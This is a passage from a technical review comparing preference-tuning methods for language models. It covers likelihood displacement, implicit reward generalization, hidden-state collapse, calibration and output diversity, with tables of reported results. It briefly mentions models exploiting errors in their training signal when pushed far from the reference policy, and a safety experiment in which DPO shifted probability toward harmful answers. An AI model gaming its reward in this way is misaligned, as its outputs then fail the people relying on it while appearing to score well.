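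Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after a correction for length, prevented the drop. Adding an imitation term to the loss also prevented it but raised refusals less than filtering did. DPO on a different, human-labeled set of answers caused no displacement. The pairs determine whether the weakness in the loss does any harm, which explains how DPO could be so unsafe here and yet the safest method on the training source in Janiak and colleagues' first experiment.

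Raheja and Pochhi attribute displacement to the limits of offline data. But the models in the safety experiment wrote their own training answers, so collecting pairs from the model once, before training, is not enough to prevent displacement. An online method would sample the answers that had gained probability, and a good reward model would give harmful ones low scores. That should stop a catastrophic shift early, though the DPO experiments did not test this conjecture.

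*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that displacement also occurs on test data and warns that it could harm generalization. The paper links it to datasets such as UltraFeedback, where several models answer the same prompt and the preferred and rejected answers are often similar. Razin and colleagues note, however, that DPO has improved many models' general abilities, so most displacement is probably benign. Benign displacement could still change how varied a model's answers are without affecting its win rate.

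### DPO's built-in reward on unfamiliar answers

A DPO model defines an implicit reward for each answer, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which can be used to rank answers the model has not seen. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared this reward with an explicit reward model, the kind that PPO uses. Both fitted the training data about equally well. Across five out-of-distribution settings, the implicit reward's accuracy was lower than the explicit model's by 3% on average and 7% at worst.

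Explicit and implicit reward models can use the same language model, data and loss. They differ only in the last step, where the explicit one computes a score from the hidden state for the whole answer and the implicit one adds up token probabilities. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove that an implicit reward model does not have to learn to write good answers in order to recognize them, contrary to one explanation for the gap. They also trained both kinds to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward model was right on 99.3% of test pairs and the explicit one on 98.0%, although the implicit one could not produce a single correct route.

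Razin and colleagues' explanation is that the implicit reward depends more on exact wording than an explicit reward model does. If a preferred answer starts with "Yes", making "Yes" more probable takes probability from other possible first words, including "Certainly", so an answer with the same meaning may lose reward. An explicit reward model learns from the hidden state, which is likely to be similar for both answers. In a simplified setting with one-token answers and fixed hidden states, the researchers prove that the implicit reward does no better than chance on pairs of tokens it has not seen.

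The researchers tested this on statements the model should agree with. After training, the explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly. When the answers were paraphrased, the explicit reward still ranked them correctly every time, but the implicit reward was correct only about 2% of the time, so it had learned to rank the paraphrases backwards.

The larger experiments used six models and the UltraFeedback data. Implicit rewards did worse than explicit rewards on ordinary test answers and on paraphrased and translated ones, but did as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code. DPO's large gap between Reddit and news also involved a change of domain, so these results make it harder to attribute that gap to the implicit reward. The implicit reward could still contribute, because the theory predicts trouble with new wording,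 and news summaries differ from Reddit summaries in style as well as subject. The experiments measured how well a model ranks existing answers, so it is a conjecture that the same weakness affects what a DPO model writes for unfamiliar prompts.

### A hidden shift that barely affects the loss

Likelihood displacement describes what happens to probabilities. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, looked for a cause inside the network. They compared the final hidden state at each position before and after training and split the change into two parts:

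$$\Delta \mathbf{h}_t = \bar{\mathbf{b}} + \mathbf{r}_t$$

The vector $\bar{\mathbf{b}}$, called the common-mode offset, is the average change across positions and answers, and $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the rest of the change at position $t$. The offset was nearly the same for preferred and rejected answers. In four runs that went wrong, it lowered the average log-probability per token of both kinds of answer by 15 to 65, but changed the gap between them by less than 3. A loss that depends on the gap therefore does little to limit the offset.

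In their main experiments, Li and colleagues trained models to rank four descriptions of driving decisions by how severe their consequences would be. The loss resembles SimPO's, extended from pairs to ranked lists. Llama-2-7B picked the best answer in 99.5% of unseen lists, but when asked to write, it repeated the meaningless token "textt" in almost every sample. Li and colleagues repeated the training with 17 base-model lineages, and 14 collapsed similarly, most of them repeating a single token. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the exceptions, still wrote almost as fluently as before.

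The evidence that the offset causes the collapse is good. Adding it to an untrained copy of the model produced the same repetition, but adding random vectors of the same length did not. Subtracting half of the offset's effect from the collapsed model's token scores reduced the share of broken samples from 100% to none. When Li and colleagues penalized the offset during training, four models avoided collapse and still ranked 94% to 96% of unseen pairs correctly. A model that collapses can therefore have almost the same ranking accuracy as one that doesn't.

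How far the offset grows depends on how wide a gap each loss demands before it nearly stops pushing. Li and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback pairs and had a public reward model compare each trained model's answers with those of the model it started from:

| Loss and starting model | Training length | Gap demanded per token | Broken samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, Llama-2 base | 1× | 42 | 99% | 25% |
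| SimPO, Llama-2 base | 1× | 2.4 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 1× | 3.0 | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 3× | 3.0 | 0% | 34% |
| DPO, Llama-2 base | 1× | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, Llama-2 base | 3× | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

The gap is in log-probability, so a required gap of 2.4 means the preferred answer's tokens must be about 11 times as probable on average, and no sensible text can reach a gap of 42. DPO requires a smaller gap per token because it sums log-probabilities over the whole answer, which spreads the required gap over many tokens. Its reference policy doesn't seem to be what protects it, since adding a reference policy to the per-token loss did not prevent collapse. SimPO's low win rate when trained from the base model has a different cause, because its answers became strings of unrelated words rather than one token repeated.

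Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback (not the 17 lineages), the models that ranked unseen pairs more accurately tended to write worse answers. The rank correlation between ranking accuracy and win rate was −0.78 with one reward model and −0.79 with a second. These runs used different losses and included some collapsed models, so the correlation is weak evidence of what a small gain in accuracy would do within one method. It still supports Zhang and Ranganath's objection to using ranking accuracy in place of win rate.

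This kind of collapse can't explain differences between models with similar win rates, because it would show up in the win rate. The offset is also present in healthy models, including those trained with DPO, and in a supervised model trained without any preference loss. A moderate offset might make a model's answers more alike or less reliable on new prompts before it lowers the win rate. Li and colleagues did not test this, and they trained each model only once outside their main settings.

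### Different names for the same objective

None of these mechanisms would matter when choosing between two methods that train for the same thing. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) describes a procedure for finding such pairs. The procedure starts with the margin, the difference between two answers' scores, and breaks each loss into three operations. A method can add a term to each answer's score, multiply the margin by a weight, or pass the margin through an increasing function. Methods that reduce to the same standard form have the same best policy and always agree on which of two answers should rank higher.

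Gaikwad applied the procedure to 33 methods, of which 25 reduced to 14 forms. The largest group contains DPO and nine other methods. One of these, SPPO, comes from game theory and treats training as a contest between policies, but rearranging its terms gives exactly the DPO margin. A developer who switches from DPO to SPPO therefore has no reason to expect the objective itself to change the model's behavior.

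However, most methods in the controlled comparisons are not duplicates of DPO. IPO has its own form, consistent with its different optimum in the 60/40 example. KTO does not reduce to any of the forms, because the weight of a pair depends on where its answers lie relative to a reference point. PPO has no pairwise margin, so the procedure does not apply to it.

How strongly GRPO favors one answer over another depends on what else the model wrote for the same prompt, which is never true of DPO. Suppose answers A and B have rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. If they are the only two in their group, GRPO's normalization gives them advantages of 1 and −1, a difference of 2. If the group also contains answers with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2, the difference between A and B shrinks to about 0.9. This proves that the objectives differ, but it doesn't show whether the difference would make a model more varied or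 better on unfamiliar prompts.

Gaikwad's table gives SimPO and ORPO the same form, which is harder to accept. SimPO averages over tokens, and unless ORPO does too, the two can rank a long answer and a short one differently. The original ORPO loss also has an imitation term, which does not compare answers and so does not fit the scheme.

Gaikwad also points out that equivalent objectives can have gradients of different sizes and end with different parameters. The group that includes DPO contains both offline and online methods, which train on different answers. The equivalence therefore rules out one source of different behavior, but coverage and finite training can still produce differences. A method's name also doesn't determine its settings. On pairs, the per-token loss in *ECHO* is SimPO's loss without the margin $\gamma$ and with a beta of 0.12 instead of 2.5. After the same amount of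 training on the same data, one of these losses made Llama-2 repeat a single token in nearly every sample and the other did not.

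## Do equally preferred models know equally well when they are right?

With a small beta, a model can give a 98% probability to an answer that 60% of people prefer, even if that answer is wrong. Preference tuning could therefore harm calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right, without lowering the win rate. It is harder to tell whether some algorithms harm calibration more than others, partly because researchers measure confidence in different ways.

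### Three kinds of confidence

Token probabilities are the most direct measure. On a multiple-choice question, an experimenter reads off the probabilities of the letters A to D and divides each by their sum. Open questions are harder, because a model can word the same answer in many ways and each wording gets only part of the probability. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, get around this by showing the model its own answer and asking whether it is correct. The confidence is then

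$$c = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

A model can also state its confidence in words, for example as 9 out of 10. This number is part of the text, so training can change it separately from the token probabilities.

Confidence can also be measured by agreement across repeated samples, which requires neither token probabilities nor stated confidence. If a model answers a question 20 times and 18 of the answers mean the same thing, its confidence is 90%. This measure depends directly on per-input diversity, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 100% even when that answer is wrong. Xie and colleagues consider repeated sampling especially problematic for models trained with reinforcement learning. The experiments in this section use token probabilities or stated confidence instead.

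### Calculating the calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An experimenter sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b)\big|$$

Suppose Models C and D write identical answers to 100 questions and each get 70 right. Model C is 95% confident every time, so all its answers fall in one bin and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 25 percentage points. Model D is 90% confident on 50 questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 50% confident on the other 50, of which it gets 25 right. Its ECE is zero. A judge who reads only the answers would give both models the same win rate.

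A low ECE is not enough to make confidence useful. Model E also gets 70 right and is 70% confident every time, so its ECE is zero, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to check. This problem shows up in AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Models C and E score 0.5, which is chance level, and Model D scores 0.74.

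ECE also falls when a model becomes more accurate. If Model C answered 80 questions correctly and stayed 95% confident, its ECE would drop from 25 to 15 points, but its confidence would be no better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

### From GPT-4 to newer models

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) traces the concern about calibration to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which found that calibration became poor after RLHF. Xie and colleagues credit Tian and colleagues with showing, also in 2023, that RLHF causes systematic overconfidence.

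Xiao and colleagues call the problem universal, but their choice of models weakens this claim. They picked four models partly for their poor calibration and left out Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B after finding its calibration decent.

Xie and colleagues measured the calibration of five newer open models on seven tasks. The average ECE was 11 points for GLM-4 9B, 12 for Qwen3 30B, 16 for both Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 12B, and 26 for Gemma 3 4B. On trivia questions, Gemma 3 4B was right 53% of the time and had an ECE of 41 points, which implies an average confidence of about 94% if it was overconfident in every bin. GLM-4's ECE was between 2 and 9 points on the four tasks with fixed answer options, but 32 on trivia. Overconfidence is therefore common among these models, but its size varies by model and task. All five are small and older than the leading systems of 2026, so the figures may not apply to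 those systems.

### SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same data

Xie and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same data, which covered all seven tasks and the question of whether an answer was correct. The starting model had already been through GRPO. ECE is in percentage points:

| Training | Accuracy, all tasks (%) | ECE, all tasks | AUROC, all tasks | Accuracy, GSM8K (%) | AUROC, GSM8K |
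|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 16.3 | 0.81 | 92.5 | 0.77 |
| SFT | 82.0 | 3.4 | 0.88 | 94.6 | 0.90 |
| GRPO | 80.6 | 13.5 | 0.81 | 94.2 | 0.80 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 11.7 | 0.79 | 93.8 | 0.63 |

The abstract reports that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but both lowered the ECE. Higher accuracy could account for most of GRPO's improvement, since accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8. DPO's ECE fell by more than its accuracy rose, but its AUROC also fell slightly.

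The GSM8K results are the most informative about the algorithms, because the three trained models are within one point of each other in accuracy. Given one right and one wrong answer, the SFT model is more confident in the right one about 90% of the time, the GRPO model 80% and the DPO model 63%. However, Xie and colleagues did not measure win rates, so these models may not be equally preferred.

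A small calculation shows why SFT might have an advantage. Suppose a model can't tell a group of its answers apart, and 70% of them are right. When the model is asked whether each answer is right, SFT trains it to reply "Yes" for 70% of them and "No" for the rest. The loss $-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$ is lowest when the probability $p$ of "Yes" is 0.7. If reinforcement learning instead gives one point for each correct verdict, the expected reward is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, which increases with $p$, so the best policy always replies "Yes". Like a win rate, this reward is linear in the policy, so maximizing either one favors certainty.

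The researchers also trained the SFT model on the exact judgments they tested it on, so its low ECE is weak evidence of how well calibrated an ordinary chatbot would be after SFT on conversations.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern. SFT reduced ECE to around 7 points on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, and to about 4 on a content-moderation dataset, while GRPO hardly changed it. GRPO improved accuracy more. However, the GRPO models reasoned before answering, while the SFT models learned only the final answer, so the models differed in more than the training algorithm.

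The difference between SFT and DPO nearly disappeared when *CritiCal* (2025) used each to train directly for calibration, by teaching models to critique confidence. The content of the training examples may therefore matter more than the loss function.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the entropy term in Soft Preference Learning also helps calibration. They took Mistral-7B after SFT on UltraChat and trained it on UltraFeedback. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the DPO model was less well calibrated than the SFT model. Raising $\alpha/\beta$ reduced calibration error until it was lower than the SFT model's, with accuracy similar to DPO's. The paper's Arena-Hard scores come from models with a different starting point and different preference data, so they don't show whether these models had equal win rates.

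The theory behind the method does not guarantee this result. If 70% of people prefer a misconception, a policy that mirrors their preferences will give it a probability of 70%. That policy is calibrated to opinion, which is a good guide to the truth only when people are usually right.

### Why confident wording may win

A judge who can't check an answer may well prefer "The bridge opened in 1932" to "I think it was 1932, but I'm not sure". Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found this bias in reward models. They added a random confidence score to each answer in pairs from the RewardBench dataset, between 7 and 10 for high confidence and between 0 and 3 for low.

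When two answers were identical except for their confidence scores, the reward models consistently favored the one with the higher score. This is reasonable for a good answer, but they did the same for answers that people rejected. When the better answer had a low confidence score and the worse one had a high score, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than without the scores. A DPO model's implicit reward had the same bias.

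Leng and colleagues did not test the LLM judges that chat benchmarks use. Those judges may share the bias, but a judge that writes its own answer first, as Arena-Hard's judge does, is more likely to notice a confident mistake.

### Similar win rates, different calibration

The bias matters most when a reward model scores stated confidence during training. Leng and colleagues used PPO to train several versions of Llama3-8B from the same SFT model. For one version, they requested a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the ordinary reward model.

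PPO-M used a reward model with extra training to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. PPO-C kept the ordinary reward model but removed the stated confidence before scoring the answer, then adjusted the reward:

$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the answer's score, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent scores and $s$ is the stated confidence. A stated confidence of 90% adds 0.8 to an answer's reward if the answer scores one point above average, and subtracts 0.8 if it scores one point below.

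The next table gives accuracy and calibration on CommonsenseQA, where the models answered without reasoning first:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.8 | 20.8 | 0.59 | 10.0 |
| PPO | 76.4 | 17.3 | 0.58 | 14.6 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 77.5 | 22.2 | 0.51 | 13.4 |
| PPO-M | 77.1 | 12.1 | 0.56 | 14.1 |
| PPO-C | 77.0 | 4.6 | 0.58 | 13.7 |

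The four PPO models are within about one point of one another on both accuracy and Arena-Hard, yet their ECE ranges from 4.6 to 22.2 points. This is good evidence that models with nearly equal win rates can differ greatly in calibration. PPO-C has the same AUROC as ordinary PPO, though, so its stated confidence is closer to its overall accuracy but no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. It is still badly overconfident on harder tasks, with an ECE of 80 points when it answers GSM8K problems without reasoning.

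Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary PPO worsens calibration compared with SFT, but in their Llama results PPO had a lower ECE in nine of twelve comparisons across six datasets and two prompting styles. Much of this is due to higher accuracy. When the models reasoned through GSM8K problems, PPO raised accuracy from 55% to 74% and lowered ECE from 44 to 26 points. If both models were overconfident in every bin, average confidence rose slightly, from 98.5% to 99.6%. PPO can therefore make a model more confident while reducing its calibration error.

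The same paper allows a rough comparison of PPO and DPO. Both models started from the same SFT version of Mistral-7B, and their Arena-Hard scores were 10.5% and 13.4%, a gap close to the smallest the benchmark can detect. When they answered directly, their ECEs were within 1.5 points of each other on five of the six datasets. On TruthfulQA, the DPO model's ECE was about four points lower, but its accuracy was also higher by nearly as much. The DPO model was a public release with its own training data, so these results are only weak evidence that the two algorithms affect stated confidence similarly.

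None of these studies trained one base model with several preference algorithms, matched the resulting models by win rate and then compared their calibration. They also leave out KTO, ORPO, IPO and SimPO. The evidence supports the claim that models with similar win rates can differ greatly in calibration, but it doesn't support ranking preference algorithms by calibration.

### Repairing calibration after training

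The simplest fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling. The experimenter applies a temperature $T$ to the reported probabilities of the answer options, without changing how the model samples, and chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest ECE on a set of questions with known answers. On a yes/no question, a $T$ of 3.5 lowers a confidence of 95% to 70%.

The answers and the win rate therefore stay the same while the ECE changes. But the method can't alter a confidence score that the model writes in its answer.

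Temperature scaling also can't add information. Applying it to Model C's yes/no answers would produce Model E, which has no calibration error but can't separate right answers from wrong ones. In Xie and colleagues' GSM8K test, confidence comes from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and a single temperature never changes which of two answers has the higher confidence, so rescaling would leave the DPO model's AUROC at 0.63.

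Xiao and colleagues compared temperature scaling with a short extra round of SFT, in which the model learned the correct letters for 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The table gives ECE on new questions from the same sources and benchmark scores before and after the extra SFT:

| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, extra SFT | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
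| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu (DPO) | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 21.4 → 22.6 | 44.6 → 45.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B (DPO) | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 24.2 → 22.9 | 19.4 → 19.2 |
| Mistral-7B (DPO) | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 26.0 → 26.8 | 18.9 → 18.3 |
| Vicuna-7B (RLHF) | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 2.6 → 2.6 | 1.0 → 1.0 |

The extra SFT removed most of the calibration error and barely changed the benchmark scores. However, the two OLMo 2 versions were not equally preferred. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the recalibrated model's answers 62% of the time, although that model scored slightly lower on AlpacaEval.

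Temperature scaling was less dependable on science questions from a source that neither repair had used. It lowered OLMo 2's ECE only from 13.3 to 11.6 points, while the extra SFT lowered it to 2.3. Temperature scaling did better than the extra SFT with Vicuna, and the two were almost equal with the Tulu model. All of these tests used multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether the repaired models are better calibrated when they write long answers.

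Training for higher accuracy can undo some of the improvement in calibration. When Xiao and colleagues also trained the Tulu model on the text of the questions, its accuracy on new questions from the same sources rose from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 9.0 points, even with a penalty for calibration error. Training on the penalty alone brought ECE close to zero but reduced accuracy to 25%, the same as guessing among four options.

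Xie and colleagues tested the practical value of better calibration with a system that answered trivia questions from memory and looked up a source only when its confidence was below a threshold. With the original Qwen3 model, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions looked up from 25% to only 31%, because few confidence values fell in between. With the SFT model, the share rose from 2% to 84%, so a developer could use the threshold to control how often the system searched. At a threshold of 70%, the SFT model looked up 58% of the questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up every one.

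## Is the algorithm responsible, or the data, the tuning and the base model?

In Xie and colleagues' experiment, SFT produced the best-calibrated model partly because its training examples included the same kind of judgments as the test, so the data may have contributed as much as the algorithm. The same doubt applies to most other differences between tuned models, because experimenters who change the algorithm often also change the data, the length of training or the distance from the reference policy.

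### The stage at which variety disappears

Researchers can find which stages of training reduce the diversity of a model's answers by measuring it after each stage. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) did this for models trained in a controlled setup. It measured the diversity of next-token predictions separately from the diversity of finished answers, and reported that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently.

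Other researchers attribute the loss of diversity to different training stages. In *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that SFT made models more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it in several, and that reinforcement learning did not reverse this loss. In narrative writing, Peeperkorn and colleagues found that diversity dropped most at the DPO stage.

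Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, suggest that the stage depends on the training data. They measured 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an openly released 7B model. Its Think and Instruct versions both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but with different data. The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. On 15 tasks, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured diversity of content with Sentence-BERT. The table gives the results as percentages of the base model's diversity:

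| Version | Lost or gained by the end of SFT | Change during DPO | Change during RL | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Think's SFT data came from only two teacher models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct SFT also started from the Think SFT model rather than the base model. The Think SFT model had kept 38% of the base model's diversity, and Instruct SFT raised the figure to 62%, so a round of SFT can add diversity. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the increase to the broader data, though they acknowledge that retraining a collapsed model may have its own effects.

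DPO removed about a tenth of the diversity remaining in Think before that stage, and more than a third of that remaining in Instruct. The proposed explanation is that, after SFT, both the preferred and rejected answers were close to what Think would usually write, so DPO could do little to separate them. This is hard to confirm because the two DPO datasets also differed. Still, the stage that appears to cause the collapse depends on the model studied, since it is SFT in Think but DPO in Instruct when Instruct is measured from its actual starting point.

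Think and Instruct were trained on different data but ended with almost the same content diversity, at 0.12 and 0.11, compared with 0.32 for the base model. The data had more effect on when diversity was lost than on how much remained. This counts against the simplest version of the data explanation, and Karouzos and colleagues think that raising the final level may require a different algorithm. They could not test this because they had no models trained on the same data with different algorithms.

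RL-Zero kept most of its diversity but improved much less than Think. It answered 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 93% for Think, and a judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time. Diversity also depended on the reward. Versions rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

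On algebra problems, the mathematics version of RL-Zero and the Think model with its written reasoning switched off each got about 49% right. RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as varied, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15%, compared with 7% for Think. The models differ in data as well as algorithm, so the result doesn't identify the cause, but it does show that models with similar accuracy on single answers can differ in how much they gain from sampling several.

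The choice of diversity measure could have changed the conclusion. When Think wrote fiction, its diversity of content fell to 0.20 from the base model's 0.54, while its diversity of wording rose to 0.80 from 0.23. Someone who measured only wording would have concluded that training made the stories more varied.

### Distance from the reference policy

Two algorithms at their default settings can move a model very different distances from the reference policy. If the model that moved further has lost more variety, the loss function may not be the cause. Researchers can check this by saving checkpoints throughout training and plotting each one's win rate against its KL divergence from the reference policy, which gives a curve for each algorithm instead of a single score.

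Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, did this for a family of offline methods that includes DPO and IPO. Each method applies a different function $f$ to the same quantity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(\beta\rho)\big], \qquad \rho = h(y_w) - h(y_l)$$

The DPO loss is $f(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$, and the IPO loss, in the form used here, is $f(z) = (z-1)^2$. Near the start of training, a loss holds the model to the reference with a strength of roughly $\beta\,|f''(0)/f'(0)|$, which is $\beta/2$ for DPO and $\beta$ for IPO. DPO therefore needs about twice the beta to hold the model equally close, so setting beta to 0.1 for both does not give them equivalent settings.

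Tang and colleagues trained summarizers with six such functions and betas from 0.01 to 100, and evaluated them with an 11B preference model instead of human judges. The six curves looked alike, with similar peaks at similar KL divergences, but the betas that produced the peaks differed by about a factor of ten. In a second test, with Google's PaLM-2 as the judge, the methods again performed about equally well, and choosing a good beta mattered more than choosing a method.

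All of the curves rose and then fell, because a model that moves too far from the reference policy begins to exploit errors in its training signal. Most win rates therefore occur twice, once before the peak and once after it. Of two models with the same score, one may have barely left the reference policy while the other is overtrained and past its peak. Their output diversity could well differ even if the same algorithm had trained both.

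Two models can have the same win rate and the same KL divergence from the reference policy but differ in variety. Suppose the reference policy gives answer A a probability of 50% and answers B and C 25% each, and all three are equally likely to win. One tuned model always writes A, and another writes B half the time and C half the time. Both have the same win rate and a KL divergence of $\ln 2$ from the reference. Tang and colleagues plotted only win rates, so their results support the view that tuned offline losses score alike but don't show whether the models are equally varied.

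### Training for too long

Extra training can reduce variety even when the algorithm, data and base model stay the same. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers. They measured Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, average Pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

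If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose further training lowers $p$ from 1% to 0.1% on one problem. Pass@1 falls by less than a percentage point, but Pass@256 falls from 92% to 23%. A small gain on an easier problem would hide the loss in average Pass@1.

During training, the model attempted each problem eight times. The share of problems it got right at least seven times rose from 16% to 64% over the twenty passes, so most of the later training went to problems it could already solve. These updates made its most likely solutions even more likely but did little to improve accuracy. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no correct attempts, Pass@256 rose above the base model's on two hard benchmarks. Training only on problems the model solved more often tended to lower Pass@256.

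Stopping early preserved much of the lost variety. The table gives results on OlympiadBench for a reinforcement learning method that puts less weight on correct answers, and for Chen and colleagues' own method, which mostly ignores problems that the model has already solved:

| Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 78.5 |
| Existing method, 20 passes | 38.5 | 73.7 |
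| Existing method, 5 passes | 36.3 | 77.4 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 37.1 | 78.5 |

Training length explains much of the drop here, but the new method beats early stopping on both measures, so the algorithm matters too. The experiments used only one training set and 7B models, and Pass@k is a weak measure of variety in chat. The results are still a reason to distrust comparisons that train every model for a default number of passes, because one algorithm may overtrain sooner than another.

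### Fresh answers and fixed answers

In Karouzos and colleagues' earlier comparison of domains, the adaptation data often mattered more than the objective. How much the model has changed since the data was collected may be just as important.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the IPO loss both offline and online. At the same KL divergence, the online models generally had higher win rates on all four datasets, and their best scores were also higher. The researchers searched over more settings for the offline version, so poor tuning is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

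They then saved every pair from an online run and used them for offline training in random order. Keeping the original order would have repeated the same updates and reproduced the online run, but the shuffled pairs barely helped on three of the four datasets. Pairs written by the final, much better model didn't close the gap with online training either. Neither the range of answers nor their quality was enough, and the pairs worked best when they came from roughly the current version of the model.

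These models had only 770 million parameters, but Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found a similar effect with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained it with DPO on its own answers, ranked by a reward model, and varied how often they replaced the model that generated the answers with the latest version:

| Training | Generating model updated | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) |
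|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3 |
| DPO | never | 53.2 |
| DPO | every 10 steps | 81.6 |
| DPO | every step | 83.1 |
| GRPO | every step | 75.2 |

Using fresh answers raised DPO's score by 30 points without changing the loss. Online DPO led GRPO by eight points here, but GRPO led by four on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge. The benefit of fresh answers could explain why GRPO beat DPO so clearly in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments. DPO also learned from the model's own answers there, but if those came from an early version of the model, they would have become less useful as training went on.

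Whether this is an effect of the algorithm or the data depends partly on what counts as the algorithm. The loss is the same, but collecting new answers is part of what makes a method online. The two studies measured quality, not variety, so they don't show whether new answers would make a model more or less repetitive.

Answers from another model can be much less useful for training than a model's own. In *CroCo* (2026), a paper on training across languages, DPO on answers from aya-3B improved EuroLLM-9B by at most 1.7 points, much less than DPO on EuroLLM's own answers. The paper attributes the gap to the source of the answers rather than their quality, since the method had worked well when aya-3B trained on its own answers. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) instead emphasizes the diversity of the candidate answers. A model whose output diversity has already collapsed would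 have trouble supplying diverse candidates, as Think's small change during DPO suggests.

The source of the training text also affects output diversity directly. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic data from several sources can keep output more varied. In *Learning by Surprise* (2024), Llama2-7B lost linguistic diversity when trained repeatedly on AI-generated documents, but not when trained on human-written ones.

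Human preferences can also favor uniformity. Skobelev and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which annotators tended to prefer answers to which a base model assigned high probability, even when the alternatives were equally correct. A perfect reward model would learn this preference, and any algorithm that maximized its reward would make the trained model's answers more conventional.

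The algorithm matters as well as the data, because changing the loss can restore variety while the data stay fixed. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, argue that SFT makes a model's answers less varied because the model neglects rare patterns in the new data and forgets some of what it learned in pretraining. Their loss, TOFU, gives more weight to tokens that the model still predicts poorly. At a strength setting of 2, a token with a probability of 10% gets 122% of its usual weight, and one with a probability of 90% gets 3%. TOFU also keeps the model from becoming too confident. Across several models, it made answers more varied while preserving their quality.

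### An experiment to separate the causes

The base model complicates all of these explanations. DPO was safer than KTO with LLaMA-7B but not with Qwen2, and Li's ranking of algorithms reversed with model size. An experiment on one base model can't tell whether an algorithm has a general effect or only suits that model. A more informative experiment would train each of several base models under every condition, as in this small version:

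| Condition | Loss | Answers used for training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DPO | fixed |
| 2 | DPO | fresh |
| 3 | IPO | fixed |
| 4 | IPO | fresh |
| 5 | GRPO | fresh |

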